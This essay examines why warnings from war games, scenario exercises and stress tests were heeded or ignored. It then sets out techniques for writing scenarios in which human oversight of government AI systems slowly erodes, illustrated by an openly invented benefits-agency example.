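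None of this changed the policy. A few weeks after the April game, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent war game had shown to be ineffective. The CIA history found no sign that Ball got an answer. Sustained bombing began in early 1965, and the United States eventually sent more than 500,000 troops.

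One reason was that powerful people did not trust the games. According to Schneider and Ganz, LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara all attacked them as useless or biased, partly for giving air power too little weight. The criticism had some merit. Mark Moyar, a historian on the Hoover Institution's panel, pointed out that SIGMA mostly tested gradual pressure, not the heavy bombing that the Joint Chiefs wanted. A general could therefore accept the result and conclude that the United States should bomb more heavily.

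The critics also had no attractive alternative to offer. Robert H. Johnson, a State Department official, led a study group in early 1964 that reached the same conclusion as the games. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Johnson admitted the group could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. Policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement that was likely to end in a communist victory, so they felt they had no choice. The CIA history adds that, before the group had finished its report, Rostow assured the secretary of state that bombing could work.

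It is uncertain whether the president knew about the games. Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read the results, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got beyond McNamara's desk. Jacquelyn Schneider guessed, while chairing the panel, that the administration never meant the games to inform its decisions and that they kept the Joint Chiefs occupied until after the November election. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also a senior official, later described the planning of that spring as an "emotional safety valve".

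The following summer's game came too late. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) dates it to 26–30 July, and President Johnson announced the decision to send large numbers of troops on 28 July. The organisers had planned to brief senior officials for several hours but got thirty minutes, and the game's director complained about this for three paragraphs in the final report.

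SIGMA's accuracy is easy to overrate. Schneider warns that much of it came from the control group's hunches, which happened to be roughly correct, and that many more runs might have ended quite differently. The agreement between games is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because some of the same people appear to have played on the red team in both 1964 games.

McNamara did listen to some research on the same question. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia, told the panel about two RAND studies. One team conducted about 145 interviews, mostly with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, and concluded that the insurgents were cohesive and highly motivated. Officials heard this after they had committed to intervening, and continued anyway. Another RAND analyst, Leon Gouré, argued that air power was breaking the insurgents' will and that villagers would blame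 the Viet Cong for the bombs. Many at RAND objected, but Gouré briefed McNamara regularly. So officials acting on a finding is poor evidence that it was sound.

### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

The usual example of a scenario exercise that people did use comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist at its French subsidiary, knew of Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is his own account as the planner.

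Since 1965 Shell had planned six years ahead with a system that assumed the future would be much like the present. It then commissioned longer-range studies, and the results were alarming. Demand for oil was about to outrun the world's spare capacity, so buyers would lose their advantage over sellers. The producers around the Gulf would probably restrict output to make their one valuable resource last. Shell's planners thus had their main insight before the company adopted scenarios in 1971, but they lacked a way to make managers act on it.

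The first scenarios didn't help. In France, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market, into four futures, which suggested four obvious and conflicting strategies. The next set was for the whole company. One scenario continued existing trends, while the others had higher taxes on oil, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers read them but didn't find any decisions to make.

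Wack attributed this to the scenarios, which gave the managers uncertainty but no help in judging it. He did not think the managers were timid, because they routinely staked between $5 million and $50 million on wells that might be dry. When they drilled, though, they had geological theory and comparisons with similar sites to guide them.

So the planners asked what each oil-producing country wanted. On their figures, Iran would add to its reserves for about five years and then start to run them down, whichever of the four scenarios came true. A government in that position would do better to raise prices than to keep expanding production. Wack called such things "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the towns downstream will flood within days. By working through these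 elements, managers learned that some of the futures they were counting on could not happen.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and embargoed several countries, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack writes that Shell's management was ready for such a crisis, though not for its timing. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with establishing its reputation for scenario planning. Fiott (2019), in *Stress Tests*, gives the familiar account that the planners expected oil to rise from $2 a barrel to $10 by 1975 (it reached $13) and that Shell built up its stocks in time to reduce the impact.

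There are good reasons to discount this story. Much of it comes from Shell and from the man who ran the programme, and nobody can say how Shell would have done without scenarios. In the four scenarios of 1971, the producing governments never took more than five dollars a barrel, in 1970 money, up to 1985. Any claim that Shell foresaw the price therefore has to rest on later scenarios. The historian Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Shell also used scenarios to answer OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth. Both described oil as a limited resource, and Shell responded with images of a future market full of innovation. If that is right, the scenarios were partly advocacy. Shell's leaders did not always value the scenarios either. Fiott notes that they nearly closed the scenario unit three times in almost fifty years.

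The evidence supports the more modest claim that scenarios helped some managers take seriously a conclusion their own analysts had already reached. This happened only after the planners had tied the story to decisions the managers recognised.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command held an exercise to test new ideas about how a force with superior information could win quickly. The exercise combined live troops with simulation, involved some 13,500 people, and cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

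Blue expected to eavesdrop on red's electronic communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. When blue's fleet approached with an ultimatum, red struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation it sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. According to Van Riper, they then told red to switch on its air-defence radars where blue could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing troops ashore. Van Riper also found that red's units were getting orders that contradicted his own. He stepped down partway through and later told reporters that the organisers had scripted a blue victory.

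The organisers replied that they had never planned one long unscripted contest. They had real troops and ships for only a few weeks, and the troops needed to practise landings, which they could hardly do without a fleet. Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it made more sense to return "killed" troops to the exercise and get another thirteen days of experiment out of them than to leave them idle.

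That is a fair defence of refloating the ships, but it doesn't justify treating what happened afterwards as support for the new ideas. The command conceded in its final report that constraints on red had eventually left the outcome scripted. The organisers were trying to train a force and test a concept in the same event, and they put training first when the two aims conflicted. The UK Government Office for Science has a rule against altering a scenario to make a policy look better, which is meant to prevent this. A restart is harmless as long as the report gives the first result as prominently as the last.

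One of the concepts being tested was "effects-based operations", which meant planning attacks by their predicted effect on the enemy's whole system. The command kept it until 2008, when a new commander, James Mattis, told staff to stop using the term, citing Israel's experience in Lebanon two years earlier.

### Crimson Contagion

In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion. *Stress Testing Governance*, a study of government exercises by the law professor Van Loo, describes its design. No one rigged the exercise. Planning began under President Obama, and the exercise took place under President Trump. For eight months, officials from federal agencies and twelve states used meetings and conference calls to role-play their response to a fictional disease that spread from China and infected 110 million Americans.

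In October 2019 HHS drafted a report on what had gone wrong. The law put HHS in charge of the federal response but did not give it enough money or authority over other agencies to lead. Participants were unsure when FEMA should take over. States didn't know whom to ask for supplies. Agencies collected information in different forms for different purposes, and officials often did not know which reports to send to whom. The country also could not quickly make enough masks, syringes and other equipment.

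The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came three months later, and by then the government had fixed almost none of these problems. President Trump had signed an order in September to speed up flu vaccine production, but the stock of masks was still low, and states later bid against one another for them. The government had also not decided who would lead the response. The secretary of health chaired the White House task force from January, the vice-president took it over in February, and FEMA began to coordinate the response in March.

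Three months was enough time to write down who would lead and when the lead would pass to someone else, though not to build factories or get a law through Congress. HHS had held the exercise voluntarily, and no law required anyone to respond to the report.

The exercise also put little strain on testing, because its imaginary disease was a type of flu, which laboratories already knew how to detect. In February 2020 the government's first test kits for the new virus were faulty, and for weeks officials could not see where it was spreading. Fixing every problem listed in the October report would not have prevented this.

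### Stress tests with legal force

Van Loo counts Crimson Contagion as a stress test. The term comes from engineering, where people have tested whether structures would break under extreme loads since the sixteenth century. Doctors now do something similar when they put heart patients on a treadmill and raise the speed. Government agencies have applied the idea to organisations. US regulators require major airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least every three years, and HHS requires an annual test of hospital evacuation as a condition of some of its funding. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, regulators around the world made power plants simulate similar breakdowns.

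Rules like the one for airports require someone to hold an exercise. For banks, American law also attached a consequence to the result. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, regulators tested whether the nineteen largest bank groups could survive a worse recession than most forecasters expected. Ten could not, and together they were about $75 billion short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The regulators gave them six months to raise it, and the Treasury was prepared to provide whatever they could not raise from investors.

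Congress made the tests annual in 2010. At first the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could veto a bank's plan to pay dividends, as it did to Citigroup in 2014. From 2020 it used the test to set each large bank's capital requirement directly. The bank has to hold an extra buffer of

b = max(2.5%, (c₀ − c₁) + d)

where c₀ is its capital at the start, c₁ is the lowest level that its capital reaches in the scenario, and d is a year of planned dividends, all as percentages of its assets weighted by risk. Suppose that a bank starts at 12%, falls to 8.5% in the imaginary recession and plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is then 4%, which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%. If its real capital later falls into the buffer, limits on dividends and bonuses take effect automatically. Nobody has to persuade the bank's directors that the scenario was realistic.

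This works because a bank's losses can be expressed as a number and because the regulator is separate from the bank. An agency that tests itself has neither advantage. Van Loo notes that agencies left to design their own tests often design them in ways that hide their failures, and suggests giving Congress, the White House or an audit office a role in designing and judging the tests.

But legal force doesn't make up for a badly chosen scenario. In the Federal Reserve's scenario for 2022, interest rates fell. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rates rose sharply and cut the value of its bonds. The bank had also grown so fast that its first stress test was not yet due. To guard against badly chosen scenarios, some supervisors add a reverse stress test, in which they assume a bank has failed and look for what could have caused it.

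### What separated the findings that people used

SIGMA's players were right about Vietnam and the officials at Crimson Contagion were right about who was in charge, yet neither result changed much in time. The findings' accuracy mattered less than whether the person who received them could act on them. Fiott gives the example of Norman Schwarzkopf, who could. When he took over US forces in the Middle East in 1988, their plans assumed a Soviet invasion of Iran. He thought a war between Arab states more likely and had his staff play out one that involved Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Schwarzkopf had chosen the question, believed the answer and commanded the people who had to prepare, whereas George Ball could only write to the secretary of state.

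To be heeded, a finding must also give its audience something they are willing to do. The banks in 2009 could sell shares and Shell could store more oil, but McNamara would have had to give up either the war or the theory behind it. This suggests that a test is more useful if testers propose an amendment and state what it would require than if they only conclude that the proposal fails. However, testers who want to be heard may then report only the faults that are easy to fix.

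Timing may matter most. Each year that the United States stayed in Vietnam added to what it would lose by leaving, so accepting a warning that had been fairly easy to accept in 1962 was almost unthinkable by July 1965. A government adopting an AI system faces a milder version of this problem as its staff retire and its contracts lengthen. An oversight rule is easiest to change before anyone has signed a contract that depends on it.

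These are only a few cases, and people remember them because something dramatic followed. Nobody keeps a list of the exercises whose warnings officials quietly acted on, or of those that warned of disasters that never came. Van Loo admits that there is little direct evidence for stress tests in government, and Dewar admits much the same about assumption-based planning. Experiments on whether scenarios improve people's judgement are separate evidence.

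Most of the exercises also dealt with sudden events. The exception is SIGMA, which dealt with a commitment that grew by small steps, each defensible on its own, and whose players found no natural place to stop.

The bank tests are useful in a different way because they are repeated. A regulator who runs the same kind of test every year can see a bank weaken before it fails. The invented licensing office could likewise give a few officials a batch of files with known errors each year, have them work at the current quota, and record the share of errors they catch. If that share fell below a set level, the quota would have to come down, whether or not the manager agreed.

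## How is a scenario of slow failure built?

The licensing office would set up such a yearly test only if somebody had already imagined its officials no longer reading the files. Scenario writers have four main techniques for imagining a failure like this. They can combine uncertainties about the future, work backwards from a failure, break an assumption the proposal relies on, or write forward by asking what each actor would do next. Most published examples concern shocks or distant futures, so each technique needs some adjustment to produce a decline that nobody notices.

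### Combining uncertainties

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is a two-by-two grid. The UK Government Office for Science recommends that a group first list the forces that could change its policy area and chart each one by how much it matters and how certain its outcome is. Forces that matter a lot and have uncertain outcomes are called critical uncertainties. The group writes two opposite outcomes for each of these, sorts the uncertainties into two clusters that don't depend on each other, and turns each cluster into an axis. Crossing the axes gives four futures to describe and name.

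A project on how British society might change by 2050 used two axes to build four futures. One axis ran from low to high economic growth and technological progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The futures included a "Slow Lane Society" and an "Atomised Society".

A dozen people can build a grid in four or five hours, and its four futures are easy to remember. But a grid covers only two uncertainties. A group could examine others one at a time, though Convergence Analysis points out that this misses the effects of combinations. For example, someone who would generally like advanced AI to arrive late might want it early if making it safe turned out to be easy. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield's factors for a study of EU competition law had 486 possible combinations, so they mostly assessed each factor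 separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors for advanced AI, which gave more than 15 million combinations.

General morphological analysis reduces the number of combinations by removing those with two outcomes that cannot both occur. With n uncertainties of two outcomes each, there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2n(n − 1) pairs of outcomes to check. Ruling out a single pair removes a quarter of the combinations. Checking pairs saves no work with five uncertainties, which give 40 pairs and 32 combinations, but it does with nine, which give 144 pairs and 512 combinations.

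For the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials began in 2023 with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They gave each group two extreme outcomes, which they admitted was an "unrealistically binary simplification", and got 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and kept the 13 combinations that made sense. Experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios, and the officials restored the detail lost in the simplification when they wrote the stories.

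The experts voted for futures that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". That criterion suits a workshop, but it works against slow failure, in which little of interest happens until near the end. The officials also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts they consulted thought it would require government intervention, which the scenarios exclude. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

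The June 2026 update from the UK Government Office for Science has six uncertainties because it separates job losses from AI adoption. Each is scored on a five-point scale whose ends are the plausible extremes for 2030, so even a score of 1 for capability means systems substantially better than today's. The six scales allow 15,625 combinations, from which the office used research and expert judgement to develop five scenarios. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two, and takes off in one.

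The office notes that its scenarios exclude UK policy responses and give no likelihoods, so a department can't use them alone to decide which danger deserves the most money. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although it concedes that law, culture or cost could hold back even very capable systems. Widespread use of weak AI matters more for slow failure. Robodebt was a crude system that a government used on a huge scale, but the two scenarios with the weakest AI score only 1 and 3 for adoption.

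The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, applied the same method to advanced AI. Its team cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI has sped up AI research at least threefold. They removed pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types. Removing combinations because they seem irrelevant is riskier than removing them because they seem inconsistent. For example, the team considered it plausible that powerful open models could exist without large-scale misuse, but dropped those futures because misuse seemed more useful for policymakers to think about.

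Both methods are good at making people consider a world they would not have chosen, but they mostly describe where the world ends up. In the office's "Transformation Economy" scenario, people keep final approval of high-level decisions but "override AI less and less". Someone testing an oversight rule needs to study how that decline happens over the years, and the other techniques are better at describing it.

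### Working backwards from a failure

A reverse stress test starts with the damage and works back to a cause. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) ran one on 110 banks. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, somewhat more than the typical loss of about 2.25 to 2.5 points in past crises. Banks could assume only the support that governments had already approved, and they had to say how they would limit the damage.

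In the usual European stress test, every bank faces the same scenario, but in the reverse version each bank devises its own. According to an ECB press release (2026), the reverse test puts more emphasis on whether a bank understands how events could hurt its particular business. The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and broken supply chains, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East.

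Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB warns that if a bank reaches it only in an implausibly severe scenario, the bank may be safe or its model may barely respond to shocks. Similarly, if a writer can make an oversight rule fail only by inventing a coup, the rule may be robust, or the writer may have assumed that officials keep reading carefully however many files they get.

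Many of the banks' rescue plans also relied on the same actions, a weakness that no bank could see from its own plan. About 59% of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends and 40% planned to sell assets, but assets are harder to sell when many banks are selling at once. A public body that plans to fall back on hiring human reviewers could likewise find every other public body hiring them in the same year.

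To use the technique on a governance proposal, a writer first describes the failure in terms an observer could check, such as "no official can explain any of last month's refusals, although every audit since the rule began has been clean." The writer then asks what must have been true a year earlier, chooses the most ordinary cause that would be enough, and repeats this until the story reaches the present. The ECB took its target from past crises, so banks understandably wrote about shocks, but a writer looking for slow failure should rule shocks out.

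Someone who knows the ending can nearly always invent events that lead to it. The finished scenario therefore needs a second reading, from start to finish, to check that each person would have acted as described without knowing what came next. A scenario that passes this check shows only that the failure is possible.

Backcasting also runs from the future to the present, but it starts from an outcome that people want. The Government Office for Science suggests that governments identify the future they want for AI and then work back to a plan for reaching it. Suppose the aim is that in ten years experienced officials still overrule an AI system when it is wrong. If officials need five years of handling whole cases to become that good, the agency must recruit them by year five and reserve some cases for them to learn on without the system. A proposal that provides for neither has a gap, which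 the writer can find without describing a failure. Backcasting is good at finding needs with long lead times but poor at finding opposition, because everyone in the scenario is working towards the goal.

### Breaking an assumption

In Dewar's assumption-based planning, each scenario starts from a broken assumption, but proposals rarely list their assumptions. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a way to find them. The method is to answer four questions about each proposal (why govern, what to govern, who governs and how) and then compare the answers. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the people named could use the tools, and comparing "how" with "why" shows whether the tools would achieve the aim.

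This method was applied to five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own safety measures, a plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, a framework from four senators, and SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Four of the five assume that government has enough skilled staff for technical work such as setting standards. Four assume that independent auditors exist and have the capacity and access to examine AI systems. All five need information to pass between developers, users and government, so information fragmentation would damage all of them. The proposals overlap much less on which techniques reduce risk. For example, only SB-1047 assumes that a developer can shut a model down completely.

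An assumption shared by several proposals is a good starting point for a scenario, because breaking it tests them all at once. Narayanan and colleagues warn that governments could overburden auditors by adopting several proposals that rely on them. In an invented example, three agencies adopt three sensible rules in three years, and each rule requires an audit by one of the same few firms. Each agency confirms beforehand that qualified auditors exist. By the fourth year, the firms can keep up only by accepting developers' own test results. Testing each rule separately would not have revealed this problem.

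To adapt the CSET method to slow failure, the writer should also record who keeps each assumption true, what that costs each year, and how long it would stay true if they stopped. Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals said little about the order of events, and they word the assumptions in the present tense. But an assumption like "Government has sufficient talent" might be true when a law passes and false after two hiring freezes.

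Assumptions also depend on one another. For instance, the view that government should oversee advanced AI depends on government having the resources to do it. A writer with time for only one scenario should choose the assumption that supports the most others and show it failing.

This is probably the most efficient of the four techniques, since every scenario bears directly on the proposal, but it finds only what somebody thought to put on the list.

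### Writing forward from the present

A writer can also start from today and leave the ending open. For every actor, the writer notes what it wants, what it can do and what it knows. In each period, every actor makes the move that looks best to it. The writer works out the results, updates the notes and moves to the next period. The AI Futures Project's question about equilibrium is the main check, since it reveals actors who do nothing when they have an obvious reason to act.

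The notes on what each actor knows need the most care, because a writer who knows every fact can easily have a regulator respond to one that only the supplier has. If the regulator learns that error rates have risen, the writer should be able to name the letter, log or phone call it learned this from. Often there isn't one, and the story has to continue without the regulator's help.

CFG drafted its scenarios year by year, because AI can change a lot in a single year. Several scenarios share an opening and separate only at a particular event, so readers can easily see what that event changed. CFG's first draft of an arms race between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Outside experts suggested that the two countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. Writers of slow-failure scenarios are likely to be drawn to dramatic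 endings too.

Writing forward is weakest where the writer has to guess how an organisation would respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry that would replace some of the guesswork. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act in a given scenario, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A writer can do a small version of this by asking each body separately and comparing the answers, which may show that two bodies are waiting for each other to act.

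Writing forward is the best of the four methods for showing how people would react to a rule and to one another. But it produces one course of events at a time, and a small early choice can decide the rest.

### Making the failure slow

The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers slow, persistent problems such as organised crime and reliance on global supply chains, while a separate UK government register covers acute risks. A scenario of slow failure also needs its own conventions, whichever technique the writer starts from.

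A scenario of slow failure needs jumps in time, because nobody can play or read ten years month by month. The jumps also contribute to the failure, because people forget things during them. They should land on routine dates, such as a budget, a contract renewal or a change of manager. If every jump lands on an incident, readers will learn to expect trouble at each new date. After a jump, the characters should have only the papers that a successor would inherit.

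Each step in the scenario should come with a short memo that argues for it as well as a competent colleague could have at the time. The writer should also record the best objection someone could have made and a believable reason it lost, such as "We can't afford it this year."

The proposal's warning indicators should get worse without reaching their triggers. Suppose a rule requires a review if the workload per official rises by 10% or more in a year. Managers who raise it by 9% a year will double it in eight years without a review, since 1.09⁸ is about 1.99. People who know about a limit naturally stay below it, so the managers need not be cheating. Measuring the rise from the day the rule began would catch the gradual increase.

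Several indicators can each look healthy while the whole arrangement is failing. Suppose that correcting an error takes four steps: an official notices it, the official reports it, a manager investigates, and the supplier fixes the software. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and a trigger goes off only when a step's success rate falls below 75%, no trigger goes off, but the office corrects only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its errors.

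Triggers also change over time. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that goes off too late lets harm build up undetected. Without steady funding, continuous monitoring turns into an occasional check. So in a realistic scenario, a false alarm might occur in year two, a committee might raise the threshold in year three, and the analyst who compiles the figures might leave in year five without being replaced.

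The writer should also consider missing news. Bad news prompts questions, but when a report stops arriving or a number falls to zero, it usually looks like success. At each step, the writer should ask what a governance body would have heard if someone were still looking. The examples below are invented.

| What people in the story see | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What would tell them apart |
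|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer appeals | Decisions have improved | Applicants have given up | Interviews with people who did not appeal |
| The supplier reports no faults | There were none | The supplier has stopped looking | The agency's own tests |
| Officials rarely overrule the system | The system is nearly always right | Officials no longer check it | Independent review of a random sample of cases |
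| No requests for more staff | The team is large enough | Managers expect a refusal | A week of work without the system |

The scenario should reveal which explanation is true only if someone in it spends the resources needed to check. This tests whether the proposal makes anyone do so.

### The run without the proposal

The writer needs a second run of the scenario with the same actors and pressures but no proposal. A proposal that fails after six years may still be useful, because the same arrangement might have failed after two years without it.

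A fair comparison scenario removes only the proposal and keeps the courts, auditors, journalists and laws that would exist anyway. Otherwise the proposal gets credit for preventing a failure that an ordinary lawsuit would have stopped. The AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science don't provide a fair comparison because they leave out new UK policy, and the office says it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

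The ECB's ban on assuming new government support is a useful rule for both runs. If a scenario ends well because an inspectorate that nobody has funded steps in, the writer has tested the inspectorate instead of the governance proposal.

If the two runs reach the failure at the same time, the proposal does little except add paperwork. If the proposal delays the failure, the writer can ask whether anyone would use the extra years. The proposal might also make the failure happen sooner. For example, a signature on every file could persuade a court that a person had considered each case, much as the Ombudsman's favourable report on Robodebt helped ministers dismiss their critics.

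### Changing the pace and letting things go well

The same steps can have different effects at different speeds. If ten small changes take ten years, annual reviewers see them one at a time, and by the end few people remember the start. If the changes take ten months, all of them could fall between two reviews. A proposal may work at one speed and fail at the other, so a writer should test it at both before deciding how often to hold reviews.

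A scenario should set the speed of AI progress separately from the speed of institutional change. In the June 2026 scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same score for AI capability. People stay involved in most tasks in the first because of law, custom and a shortage of computing power, while economic pressure pushes them out in the second. A writer who lets authority pass to AI simply because AI has improved leaves out the institutional changes that a governance rule might affect.

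The office generally advises that scenarios look at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty, but most of its AI material stops at 2030, with only a brief outlook to 2040. One workable compromise is to describe the technology in detail for the first few years and only in outline after that, while following the staff, contracts and budgets for a full ten years.

The office added "Augmented Growth" to give a better balance of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, the economy booms, public services improve and AI is mostly secure, but workers' skills are fading and they struggle when their systems fail. A pleasant scenario like this is a hard test for an oversight rule because there is almost no bad news to prompt anyone to investigate.

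Writers also need a version of the scenario in which relying more on AI is harmless. In that version, the system improves, people check it properly, and they hand over more decisions because the checks keep finding no problems. If a rule's triggers go off constantly in this version, users will get annoyed and start ignoring the rule, so it won't help when something is wrong.

The harmless and failing versions should open with the same documents, and the people judging them should not know which one they have. If eight groups out of ten raised the alarm in the failing version and seven out of ten raised it in the harmless one, most groups would have been reacting to an AI system gaining influence and not to evidence of failure.

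## How would a test of one oversight rule run, step by step?

An invented benefits agency uses an AI system from a single vendor to recommend whether to grant or refuse each claim. Its oversight rule requires a human reviewer to approve every decision. The rule also requires the agency to order an outside review if the average approval time per case falls by more than half in a year. The agency's figures below are also invented.

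Real agencies make similar promises. A public register in the Netherlands describes Avola, a tool for deciding benefit claims, as support for a caseworker who has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which a data check fails, the caseworker misses the error because the software seems to be just applying the law, and somebody loses a benefit they were entitled to. That scenario covers one bad decision, but a test for slow failure has to track over several years how likely the caseworker is to notice such errors.

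The tester first writes down what the agency's rule is meant to guarantee, which is that somebody with enough time to disagree with the AI has considered every claim. This assumes that reviewers keep that time, that the agency can drop a vendor whose product gets worse, and that somebody will notice a recurring error.

### Four years of approvals

At the start, 100 reviewers share 3,000 cases a day. Each reviewer spends 360 minutes a day on cases, which allows 12 minutes per case. The number of cases then grows by 60% a year, partly because AI also helps people apply. The number of reviewers falls by 10% a year because the agency has promised savings and doesn't replace everyone who leaves.

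| Year | Cases a day | Reviewers | Minutes per case | Fall in the year | Cost of changing vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100 | 12.00 | n/a | £4 million |
| 1 | 4,800 | 90 | 6.75 | 43.75% | £6 million |
| 2 | 7,680 | 81 | 3.80 | 43.75% | £8 million |
| 3 | 12,288 | 73 | 2.14 | 43.75% | £10 million |
| 4 | 19,661 | 66 | 1.20 | 43.75% | £12 million |

Each year, the time per case falls by 43.75%, to 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 56.25%, of the previous year's level. That fall is never large enough to fire the trigger, although by year four the reviewers have lost 90% of their time per case. A stricter yearly limit would only slow the loss, because managers could keep each fall just below it.

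A trigger with a fixed floor of five minutes would fire in year two, as would one that fired when the time had halved since year zero. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) uses a fixed reference point for a similar reason. Its scheme limits how much material reaches reviewers in places such as patent offices and courts, and scores each submission against typical ones from a set past period. If that period kept moving forward, AI could make every submission longer and the longest would no longer stand out.

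Naito also derives how long an office has before its work exceeds its capacity. When both change at steady rates, the answer in years is

t = ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

where s is capacity divided by workload at the start, g is the yearly growth of the workload and h is the yearly growth of capacity. If a proper review takes five minutes, the agency has s = 2.4, g = 0.6 and h = −0.1, which gives about a year and a half. Doubling the number of reviewers at the start would add only 1.2 years.

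These results follow from the growth rates, but the rates are assumptions, and 60% a year for four years is a lot. Naito cites a month in which applications to Japan's patent office reached 2.7 times the previous month's number, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. That shows how suddenly a workload can jump, but not that it will keep growing. The trigger has the same flaw at lower growth rates, though. With 20% growth and no staff cuts, the time per case would fall below five minutes in year five, and the trigger still wouldn't fire.

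The five-minute standard is also an assumption, but there is good evidence that less time means weaker review. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed US patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. When the time fell by roughly half, examiners searched less and the share of patents they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners have to grant a patent unless they can explain a refusal, so they grant more when rushed. Rushed reviewers at the benefits agency would tend to accept whatever the AI recommends.

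But this evidence doesn't show how many minutes are enough. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles that creditors win because the debtor doesn't respond. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case. An audit of 188 judgments the court had granted found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them. The audit's trained annotators took 14.1 minutes a case. The agency's rule would fail in year four if a benefit claim needed two minutes of review, but on its first day if a claim needed 14.1.

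An approval time of 1.20 minutes is less extreme than at least one reported real case. Citing internal records, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the process matches billing codes for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that clinicians can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

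### The cost of leaving

In the second run, a rival offers an equally good system that would save the agency £3 million a year. The agency wants its money back within three years, so it will pay at most £9 million to switch. Moving records, retraining staff and rebuilding links to other departments would cost £4 million at the start and £2 million more each year after that. By year three, switching would cost £10 million, so the agency stays.

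Based on these figures alone, the agency would leave immediately, since in year zero it could spend £4 million to save £9 million. The writer has to explain why it doesn't. In this scenario, the first contract lasts three years and has no early exit, so the agency asks for rival bids only after switching has become too expensive. In working out that reason, the writer also finds a cheap remedy, an earlier break date, that the calculation alone would not have shown.

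The three-year limit matters as much as the rising cost. In year three, the agency refuses to spend £10 million on a change that would save £30 million over ten years. If it could take five years to recover the cost, it would spend up to £15 million and could still leave in year five.

The vendor can do the same calculation. It keeps the contract as long as its extra charge over three years is less than the cost of switching, so by year four it can charge nearly £4 million a year more than the rival.

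If switching costs keep rising and the agency's spending limit stays fixed, the agency will eventually be unwilling to leave. The steady £2 million rise, the rival's survival until year three and the idea that only money matters are all assumptions. An agency might pay more to escape a vendor that had misled it, but it would first have to find out, and the Horizon case suggests that the vendor may hold the records it would need.

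### Sixty errors and no report

In the third run, a software update makes the AI miscount income from irregular work. Five bodies hear from people affected: the agency's complaints team, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman, the public auditor and the vendor's help desk. Each must report a pattern after it sees 25 errors with the same apparent cause. Each sees 12, so none of them reports a pattern, although together they have seen 60.

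Under this rule, the five bodies could see up to 5 × 24 = 120 errors between them without having to report anything. With a shared register and the same threshold, the twenty-fifth error would have triggered a report. If the 60 errors were spread evenly over a year, that would be after five months.

The calculation assumes that the 60 errors are all different and that each body recognises the common cause. If the five bodies had all heard from the same 12 people, there would be only 12 errors, and a register that didn't remove duplicates would show 60.

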